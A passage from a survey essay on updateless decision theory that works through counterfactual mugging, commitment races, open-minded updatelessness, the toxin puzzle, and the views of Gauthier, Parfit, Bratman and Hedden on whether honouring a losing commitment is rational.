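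*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises the more basic objection that there may be no fact about what the agent would have done if the digit had been different, which Omega has to work out. A capable agent can calculate π in many ways, some well hidden in other calculations. Omega can change the results it recognises, but it can't change all of them without changing the rest of mathematics.

Suppose the digit is really 1, and Omega will reward the agent if it would have paid had the digit been 0. To check, Omega imagines a case in which the agent's calculation of π gives 0. One agent calculates π in a way that Omega overlooks, so in the imagined case it still concludes that the digit is 1. It realises that the case isn't real and pays, since paying there costs it nothing. A second agent calculates π openly, so Omega's change convinces it that the digit is 0, and it refuses. Omega rewards only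 the first agent, because of how that agent calculates π. If that is right, Ann can't always follow the advice to reason as though she hadn't done a calculation, because it may not be definite what would have happened if the calculation had come out differently.

### What to let one's acts depend on

In a comment on Demski's defence, Martín Soto, who discussed these ideas with Demski, argues that the difficulty is general because an agent can't have both the benefits of responding to new information and the benefits of not responding to it. Others can exploit an agent whose acts depend on what it learns, but an agent that doesn't respond to what it learns can't correct its mistakes. An agent can respond to some kinds of information and not others, but it faces the same choice about each kind.

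The game of Chicken shows why. Ann and Ben drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −16. Ann could watch Ben and swerve if he goes straight. She would never crash, but if Ben knew her policy, he would go straight every time. Ann could instead go straight whatever Ben does. If he foresaw this, he would swerve, unless he was going to go straight regardless. If *c* is her probability that he would go straight regardless, her expected payoff from this policy is 4 − 20*c*, which is better than the 0 she would get from swerving only if *c* is below 0.2.

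Ann will therefore ignore what Ben does if she puts *c* at 0.1, but respond to it if she puts *c* at 0.3. She could think harder about Ben before choosing, but that is also a way of learning about him, and she might discover that he has already made up his mind. Whether to risk this depends on what she believes about him now. Soto concludes that no rule for which information to use can work for every agent regardless of its beliefs.

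Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, including by not responding at all. Soto accepts this, but the agent still has to decide beforehand which of its acts new information may affect, and agents with different priors will decide this differently. Yudkowsky's reply answers the objection that updateless agents must avoid information, but it doesn't settle what happens when two of them meet.

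If both drivers put *c* at 0.1, each decides to go straight regardless, and they crash. Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a *commitment race*. It arises among agents who consider only the consequences of their options, not how those options came about. Such agents give in to commitments they learn of, so each wants to commit before learning what the others have done. In Chicken, the winner is the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window. Who counts as "first" depends on how much each agent knew about the other when it decided, not on the time of the decision.

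Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo fears that AI systems might do so while they still understand little about one another. Two of them might each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently, and then be unable to back down when they met years later.

In a race to commit first, agents can also turn themselves into known non-reciprocators. Once Ben has irrevocably decided to take, he is no different from a Ben who was born that way. If Ann's policy is to give to anyone who can no longer change his mind, Ben has a reason to make that decision.

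Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents wouldn't reward someone for committing early to an unfair demand. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and Ann thinks $5 each is fair. If Ben insists on $6, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. He then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would do better asking for half. Ann loses too, but Ben has no reason to make the commitment.

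Kokotajlo agrees that agents who reason this way would avoid most races, but isn't confident that AI systems will be among them. Ann's method also fails if Ben committed himself without considering how she would respond. Refusing him then costs her money and deters nobody, unless other people's demands depend on what she would do.

The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" is superintelligent AI) argues that nobody needs to hurry. An agent has to commit before it examines the other's commitment, but it can delay that examination for as long as it likes. The post also proposes a way to limit the damage when two commitments clash. If both sides demand 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys a little of the other's share in response to the excess and to its own shortfall, and both end up with 47 per cent.

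Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Each side could do better by adding an exception for opponents who had made themselves immovable without knowing about the exception. If everyone added it, an agent that blindly made itself immovable would win after all.

### Possibilities that nobody had considered

So far Ann has known what might happen and disagreed with others only about how likely it was. But a prior can also leave out a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what a committed agent should do when it thinks of a new one.

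Suppose Ben moves first in Chicken and forecasts Ann perfectly. He goes straight only if he expects her to swerve when she sees him go straight. Ann has never considered that a driver might go straight regardless, so she plans to go straight whatever happens and expects a payoff of 4. When Ben goes straight, she considers that possibility for the first time.

A *closed-minded* agent sticks to its plan, while an *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of the new possibility at the start, then follows the best policy under that prior. Ann still doesn't treat the fact that Ben went straight as evidence about which kind of driver he is. If she decides she should have put *c* at 0.1, going straight is worth 2 and she continues, even though he is coming towards her. If she decides on 0.3, going straight is worth −2 and she swerves. An updating agent would swerve in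 both cases.

Open-mindedness can leave Ann open to exploitation. If she would settle on 0.3, a Ben who forecasts perfectly can foresee that going straight will make her think of the new possibility and swerve. He therefore goes straight and she gets 0, although he would have swerved if she were closed-minded. She could protect herself by refusing to act on the new possibility, but then she would crash into every driver who goes straight regardless, and that policy is worth −2 by the prior she now thinks she should have had. She can't both follow the policy that is best by her revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues define one version of open-mindedness for each aim, and prefer the one that follows the revised prior and accepts some exploitation.

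The same thing can happen in the donation game. Suppose Ann's neighbours perfectly forecast whether she will give or take, and then do the same. Suppose also that if her policy were to copy them, they would forecast that she will take. Her best policy is to give no matter what they do, and she expects 5 from each. Then Ben takes, and it occurs to her for the first time that some people take from everyone. If she is open-minded, she switches from giving to taking only if she should have expected such people to make up more than 60 per cent of her neighbours. Below that figure she gives to Ben, although she can now be certain that he is one of them.

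Macé and colleagues leave open how she should arrive at her figure. One popular rule is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged, but it doesn't determine how much weight the new one should get. Critics add that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

### Paying every week

Demski tests how long an agent should keep reasoning from an old prior with an example in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. By the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so a UDT agent pays for as long as Omega keeps asking. After a hundred weeks, it has given up $10,000 for a possibility it ruled out in the first week. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, edited in May 2026, says that UDT "in some senses, does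 not learn".

An agent could update its prior after a delay. If it always reasoned from its beliefs of ten weeks earlier, it would pay for about ten weeks and then stop, but it would still pay when Omega tossed a new coin. The usual objection is that such an agent would want to prevent its later self from stopping, so it would make itself fully updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would want to stay as it was either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when several kinds of updateless agent keep their properties over time.

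*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) offers a more definite proposal. Suppose an AI system thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will soon find out which. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual universe matters, the AI should make whatever humans turn out to want, which is worth 95 on average. But if humans value their preferred thing just as much in the universe that might have been as in the actual one, always making rainbows is worth 100 on average, while making what humans want is still worth 95. A UDT agent would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies.

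To prevent this, Demski treats the possibilities as if they were parties to a bargain. The agent must guarantee each one what it would get from an agent that updates. Of the policies that do this, the agent chooses the one with the largest product of gains. No policy benefits both sides in the puppy case, so the AI makes what humans want. In effect, the agent replaces its honest prior with a "fair" one that gives every possibility some weight.

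Demski acknowledges a flaw in the method. If the goals in two possibilities are exactly opposed, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the highest possible product of their gains is zero and the agent has no reason to make improvements that would help everyone else. One reader also thought the original answer was right, because if humans really don't mind which universe gets what they value, the AI should make whatever takes fewer resources.

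The guarantee rules out paying Omega when the coin lands tails. An agent that updates would keep its $100, while one that pays would have less and get nothing in return in that case. For the same reason, the guarantee rules out Ann's gift to Ben when the coin has left him unable to give, if that gift is considered by itself.

The result changes if the same toss also governs Ann's dealings with Carl. Suppose one outcome lets Ann give to Ben and Carl give to Ann, while the other lets Ben give to Ann and Ann give to Carl. Suppose also that each man would give to Ann exactly when she would give to him if the coin had landed the other way. A policy of giving then leaves her 3 better off however the coin lands. When the coin lets her give to Ben, she therefore helps him although he can do nothing for her, and Carl's gift is worth more to her than what she gives up.

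## Whether rationality requires the sacrifice

When no gift from Carl covers the cost, Ann has to decide whether to give to Ben for nothing. The coin has picked her, and Ben can do nothing for her. He would have given if it had picked him, but only because she is someone who would give. She will have 0 if she gives and 2 if she doesn't. Under UDT she gives. People who argue about whether this is rational often have different claims in mind:

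- **The commitment claim:** before the toss, it is rational for Ann to commit herself to giving.
- **The character claim:** it is rational to be, or to build, an agent that gives in such cases.
- **The act claim:** after the toss, when Ann knows all the facts, giving is itself the rational thing to do.

Hardly anyone disputes the commitment claim. Before the toss, a commitment to give is worth 1.5 to Ann, and she should make it even under CDT, as long as Ben hasn't judged her yet. Most people also accept the character claim, which goes further because a commitment covers only the cases Ann has thought of. Even some people sympathetic to CDT say they wouldn't build an AI system that always followed it. The act claim is the controversial one. Someone who accepts the other two can still ask why Ann should give up 2 today when nobody will give her anything in return.

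If Ben defects unconditionally and Ann can recognise that he does, all three claims are false, because even a commitment to help him would lose her 2 and gain her nothing.

### The toxin puzzle

The usual argument from the commitment claim to the act claim uses a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) quotes a version in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. Suppose he makes the offer to Ann. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account hours before she is due to drink it. She isn't allowed to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

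Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon Ann will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she sees this at midnight, she will expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how she can intend to do something she expects not to do.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, finds the same difficulty in Hume's harvest. Suppose Ann's corn ripens first this time, and she is selling her farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect. Ben will help her if she assures him that she will help him afterwards, but he can tell when she is lying. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

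1. Ann does best if she sincerely assures Ben that she will return his help.
2. She can do this only if she expects to return it.
3. If she is rational and knows it, she can expect to return it only if that will be the rational thing to do.
4. If returning it is irrational, then being rational prevents her from getting what she wants.
5. It makes more sense to judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.
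6. By that standard, the best way of deliberating has her return the help, so returning it is rational.

Gauthier concludes that Ann should also drink the toxin. He imagines her convincing the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. That would be worth doing for a million dollars, so he thinks it must also be rational for her to decide to drink, which gets her the same money without the uncomfortable night.

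His opponents can agree that it would be rational for Ann to make up her mind to drink, if she could, and still deny that it is rational to drink. They reject step 6, because the best way of deliberating might sometimes produce an irrational act. *On the Rationalist*, a paper about Kavka's puzzle, adds that even if Ann's plan gives her a reason to drink, she may have better reasons not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers do not generally agree that drinking is rational. Some count it against a theory of plans if it implies that Ann should drink.

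### Making oneself act irrationally

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denies that it must then be rational to act on it. In an example he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and will soon leave. Taking the drug was rational, but until it wears off, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does, so these acts do no further good. Parfit finds it hard to believe that they are rational just because they come from a useful disposition.

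Similarly, Ann might have been rational to become a giver and still be irrational to give to Ben. But the comparison isn't quite fair to her, because the man didn't take the drug in order to burn his manuscripts, whereas Ann planned to give in exactly this case, and her plan was worth having only because she would follow it.

Parfit's other example fits her better. Two people live on a desert island, and one regularly threatens to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The second makes himself someone who ignores threats, which once saves his life. After a rescue party lands, the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it can be rational to act on a disposition because it was beneficial in the past, the second man should keep the coconut and die, even though he would soon have been free. Parfit allows that talk of commitment has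 some appeal for promises, but sees little sense in it here.

He also objects that useful dispositions may not stay useful. Being trustworthy benefits Ann while others are deciding whether to deal with her, but often no longer does when she has to keep her word. MacIntosh made much the same objection to Gauthier's earlier theory. In the coin game, being a giver could benefit Ann only until the coin picked her.

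### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the opposite view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if a later step no longer looks best on its own. A *sophisticated* agent adopts only plans that it predicts it will want to follow later. If Ann is sophisticated, she foresees that she would keep her 2, so she doesn't plan to give. If Ben can foresee this too, he won't give either, and she loses the 1.5 the plan was worth. If she is resolute, she plans to give and does so.

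Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, objects that strong resolution seems to leave the agent too little to do when the time comes, as though the agent were a machine locked into its plan. A resolute Ann can answer that she is still free to keep the 2 and that she gives because she sees the point of her plan. She and Parfit disagree about whether that is a good enough reason.

Resoluteness also covers fewer cases than UDT. It requires Ann to carry out a plan she has made, but she may have no plan for coins that decide who can help whom, because she may never have thought about them. Under UDT she works out which policy would have been best and follows it, even if she never adopted it.

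### A plan that has to pay

Gauthier once held that Ann should carry out her commitment if it was reasonable to make it, given what she knew then. In *Assure and Threaten* he gives up this view. If the commitment has turned out badly, she now knows something she didn't know when she made it, and he sees no way to connect carrying it out with her aim of making her life go well. Under his new test, Ann should carry out the commitment only if that leaves her better off than she would have been had she never made it.

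If Ben has brought in her corn because she assured him of her help, she passes this test. She gets 5 by helping him, and would have had 2 if she had never given the assurance. But if the coin has picked her, she fails, because giving leaves her with 0 and she would have had 2 without a plan to give.

Gauthier treats most failed threats in the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben share the upkeep of a lane, and Ann threatens to let it decay if Ben stops doing his part. He stops anyway. She would still rather maintain the lane alone than lose it, so carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, and would therefore be irrational. A gift after a lost toss is more like a failed threat than a kept assurance, because in both cases Ann would give something up for a benefit she never received.

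The test can leave an agent worse off, as Gauthier shows with an example. Suppose Ann gets 5 if neither she nor Ben helps the other. If both help, she gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so assuring Ben of her help has an expected value of 6.4 to her. By the new test, she should not keep her word if she is unlucky. Ben gets 10 if both help, 9 if neither does, and 0 if he helps and she doesn't. An assurance that holds only when Ann is lucky has an expected value of 8 to him, so he doesn't help, and she gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

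Gauthier lets agents adopt general policies, which recovers some of what the test gives up. A firm may retaliate against a competitor's price cut even when that retaliation is a loss, provided the policy as a whole leaves it better off. The same could be true of Ann. Suppose she plays the coin game every year for ten years, each time with a different neighbour, and everyone gives when the coin picks them. She gains 5 each time it picks the neighbour and loses 2 each time it picks her. After ten fair tosses, she is worse off than without the policy only if the coin has picked a neighbour at most twice, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. So in most years she can pass Gauthier's test while giving to someone who can do nothing for her.

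A rational agent can't adopt a policy that might require a loss greater than everything she has gained or can expect to gain from it. Gauthier calls a threat of this kind apocalyptic, and says that a rational agent can't sincerely make one. This would also rule out taking the box with the bomb in it. But Parfit's coconut case is still a problem, because the man on the island would have died long ago if he hadn't learned to ignore threats, so he is better off with the policy even if it kills him today.

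### Regret and the present moment

Bratman (1998), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the fact that people constantly make partial plans and fill them in later. Plans would be useless if people reconsidered them at every step, so Bratman thinks there is some rational pressure to stick to them. To decide when this pressure should prevail over what an agent now prefers, he adds a *no-regret condition*, which Holton divides into two parts: the agent would be glad at the end if it stuck to the plan, and would regret it if it didn't.

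The condition works well for temptation. Someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement will regret it, and will be glad if she saved. But Ann has nothing to regret if she has a million dollars and didn't drink the toxin, if she keeps her 2 after the toss, or if she doesn't help Ben after he has brought in her corn. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the toxin puzzle. Gauthier compares keeping a plan with never having had it, while Bratman compares keeping it with dropping it now. Ann has already received Ben's help whether she keeps the plan or drops it, so that help doesn't affect Bratman's comparison.

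Ann might feel ashamed afterwards, but that could depend on her temperament. Holton describes Yuri, who loves two women and keeps breaking his commitment to each. It would clearly be rational for him to persist with one of them. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret anything he ends up doing, and if he is naturally discontented, he will never be glad. Either way, his temperament makes the condition fail. Similarly, Ann would satisfy the condition if she were loyal but not if she were easygoing, even with the same plan and payoffs.

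In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) reports that Bratman later based the condition on a broader account of what gives an intention authority to speak for the agent. On Hinchman's own account, an agent that forms an intention relies on its later self to trust that intention, and should avoid having to ask afterwards how it could have trusted it. This may make it easier to count the unlucky giver as rational, since someone can lose a fair bet and still think she was right to trust the intention behind it.

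Brian Hedden takes the strongest opposing view. In *Reasons Without Persons* (2015), he argues that what a person should rationally do depends only on what they believe and want at the time. A plan Ann made yesterday has no more authority over her than a plan somebody else made for her. If her earlier and later selves do badly because they won't cooperate, that doesn't show that either was irrational, just as it wouldn't if they were two farmers. On this view, when Ann gives to honor her earlier self's plan, she is cooperating with another non-reciprocator, because her earlier self has already done its part and can do nothing more for her. She may still want to give, but she isn't irrational if she doesn't.

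The table below shows what Ann gets in four cases, assuming each is a single meeting and she can tell which kind of Ben she has met. Parfit, Bratman and Hedden all allow her to take in every row, provided she cares only about her own payoff.

| Ben | If she gives | If she takes | If she had never planned to give | Gauthier's test | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has helped because he foresaw that she would repay him | 5 | 7 | 2 | Give | Give |
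| Would have given, but the coin picked her | 0 | 2 | 2 | Take | Give |
| Does what he forecasts she will do, and has misjudged her | 0 | 2 | 2.5 on average | Take | Give |
| Takes from everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 | Take | Take |

(In the third row, UDT has her give on the assumption that Ben would probably have expected her to take if her policy were to copy him. The average of 2.5 assumes that he is right nine times in ten.)

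### Do updateless agents end up richer?

Defenders of the act claim often move from arguments about plans to arguments about results. They argue that if rationality is supposed to help agents get what they want, the agents who end up with more must be doing something right.

Suppose 1,000 updateless agents and 1,000 updating ones each play the coin game once, each with a separate fair coin and a partner who would give exactly when they would. The updateless agents average 2.5 and the updating ones average 1. But among the agents the coin picked, about 500 of each kind, the updateless ones have 0 and the updating ones have 2. Both comparisons are correct. They differ in whether the agents being compared started out in the same position or are in the same position now.

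If a single coin toss decided for all 2,000 of them and picked them all, every updateless agent would be poorer. Their policy would still have had the higher expected value before the toss, but no actual agent would have gained by it. "Richer on average" would then mean only richer in expectation under the prior. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that just wants to maximise expected value by its prior. It still suggests that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complicated environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

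The argument from results is strongest in Demski's all-upside cases, where the agent that makes the sacrifice also gains. In mixed-upside cases, the gains go to possible selves that the agent making the decision "does not even believe in any more" (*Two Types of Updatelessness*).

One commenter on that post thought the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. On this view, the cases differ in whether the agent's own situation would have existed under a different policy. If the driver in the desert never makes mistakes, an Ann who wouldn't pay never stands at the cash machine. But an Ann who wouldn't give is still in the coin game, in the same position as the giver, and keeps her 2. Demski accepted this and added that ruling out possible situations with an all-upside policy is certainly an improvement, while a mixed-upside policy is a gamble.

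If Ben has already given because he foresaw Ann's help, then by this standard helping him has only benefits, or almost only benefits if he sometimes misjudges people. The argument from results is therefore a good reason to repay him. If Ben never had the chance to give, the argument persuades only people who already think Ann should keep judging by her prior.

### Reflective stability

Another argument for the act claim is that UDT, unlike CDT and EDT, is *reflectively stable*, meaning that an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it. If Ann follows CDT or EDT, she would pay up to 1.5 before the toss to become someone who gives, provided that Ben hasn't judged her yet. Another commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* concluded that reflective stability requires agents to be fully updateless. The commenter saw no point in studying unstable theories, because an AI system wouldn't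 keep one for long.

Demski replied that it may be impossible to be fully updateless while uncertain about mathematics. If so, theorists might have to give up reflective stability and find another way to get what they wanted from it.

Parfit reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan to an early argument of Gauthier's, and it applies here too. Suppose CDT recommends that Ann become updateless. If CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, UDT is not, because the two imply different choices after the toss. If CDT is incorrect, its recommendation doesn't matter. Either way, the recommendation doesn't show that UDT is right. A defender can answer that a good theory shouldn't recommend its own replacement. But almost any theory would do so if a rich eccentric paid the agent enough to switch, so defenders of UDT have to explain why Ben's forecast should count and the eccentric's bribe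 should not.

Reflective stability also gives an agent that never committed itself no reason to make the sacrifice. Suppose Ann first hears of UDT after the coin picks her, so she has no earlier plan to abandon. If she updates on the coin's result and then looks for the best commitment to make, she will choose to give in all future games but keep her 2 in this one. Giving in this game too would lose her 2 and gain her nothing, unless somebody will later judge her by what she does today.

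*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes the "great commitment", a single resolution to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. It recommends making this resolution as soon as possible, but suggests that people have lost almost nothing by waiting, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for the delay to matter. It also describes such commitments as a way to force one's future self to be irrational, which gives up the act claim and keeps the other two.

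The great commitment is good advice for an Ann who expects to play the coin game next year. But if the coin has already picked her, committing to "whatever it would have been good to have committed to" requires her to make today's gift, and she has no reason of her own to choose that wording over one that starts tomorrow. She might reasonably worry that making an exception today will lead her to make another next year. CDT can take account of that worry, since it concerns the effects of today's choice on her later conduct.

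A defender of UDT can say that Ann doesn't need a past commitment, because she should follow the best policy whether or not she ever adopted it. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the act claim, so reflective stability no longer helps support that claim.

### Who "Ann" is

*You're Not One "You"*, a post about FDT's criticisms of CDT and EDT, argues that supporters of rival decision theories are partly talking past one another. For example, they could mean different things by "you". If "Ann" means the woman standing at the cash machine, nothing she does there can get her out of the desert. If it means her decision procedure, then Ann was also part of the driver's forecast, and she does gain something by paying.

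On the second reading, a defender of FDT can deny that Ann gives up a sure gain. If the driver never makes mistakes, nobody has ever reached the city and kept the money. Imagining that Ann does so is like imagining that she gives and her exact duplicate takes. On this view, if Ann didn't pay, she would be dying in the desert.

A driver who is right 99 per cent of the time is harder to analyse, but we can treat him as one who judges infallibly 98 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. All the theories agree that Ann should keep her money if he tossed a coin. They disagree only about the cases where he judged infallibly, and in those cases she can't both be in the city and keep the money.

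An opponent can reply that Ann is plainly in the city. If she keeps the money, she will have learned that the driver tossed a coin, and that he would have rescued her anyway. The defender will answer that she doesn't get to decide how he made his forecast. The opponent may also think the claim that she would be in the desert is false, and that a theory shouldn't rely on false claims about what would happen, however good its advice. This is close to Schwarz's complaint about how FDT uses the word "would".

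This defence doesn't extend to the coin game, whoever is right about the driver. Ben would have acted on his forecast only if the coin had picked him, so even if he is infallible, Ann can keep her 2 without contradicting anything she has seen. Identifying Ann with her decision procedure doesn't help much either, because although the procedure may have run in Ben's forecast, it never received anything from him.

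### Whether the dispute is about a word

Both sides agree about the payoffs, and they largely agree about what Ann should commit to and what sort of person she should be. They may therefore seem to disagree only about whether to call her act "rational". One side says that giving is rational, and the other says that it is an irrational act that comes from a character it is rational to have. Someone who doubts that there are deep facts about rationality may think it unimportant which description is correct.

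Ann still has to decide whether to give, and the description can affect her decision. Suppose the driver in the desert is an unfeeling machine whose only condition is that she burn the $1,000, and it switches itself off before she reaches the cash machine. Then neither gratitude nor a duty to keep promises complicates the case. A person could be willing to burn the money and still be uneasy about the reasoning. Once Ann accepts a sure loss because the policy looks best from an earlier state of ignorance, she can no longer reject a foolish policy just because it means a sure loss. She has to work out which state of ignorance to reason from and which policy is best from there, and nobody has a settled way to do either. It would be reasonable for her to accept such losses in principle but, in practice, to distrust any argument for one that seems absurd by common sense.

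The disagreement may also be about what Ann values. Suppose she cares, too, about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and values a unit of harvest in that case *v* times as much as a unit in the actual one. If the coin is fair and Ben would give exactly when she would, giving means losing 2 units in the actual case and gaining 5 in the other. Those 5 are worth 5*v* to her, so she should give if *v* is above 0.4. An updating agent that cares only about its actual harvest has a *v* of zero, while an updateless agent facing a fair coin acts as though *v* were 1.

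If Ann has a *v* of 1, the act claim is true of her even under CDT, because giving gets her more of what she wants. She is then much like the women in Batson and Ahmad's experiment who felt empathy for a known defector, except that she cares about a harvest that nobody will ever bring in. If her *v* is zero, a defender of the act claim has to say that she should act as though she valued something she doesn't. Most people seem to be somewhere in between. They are glad to have made a good bet even when they lose it, but few would pay $100 a week for the rest of their lives to honour it.
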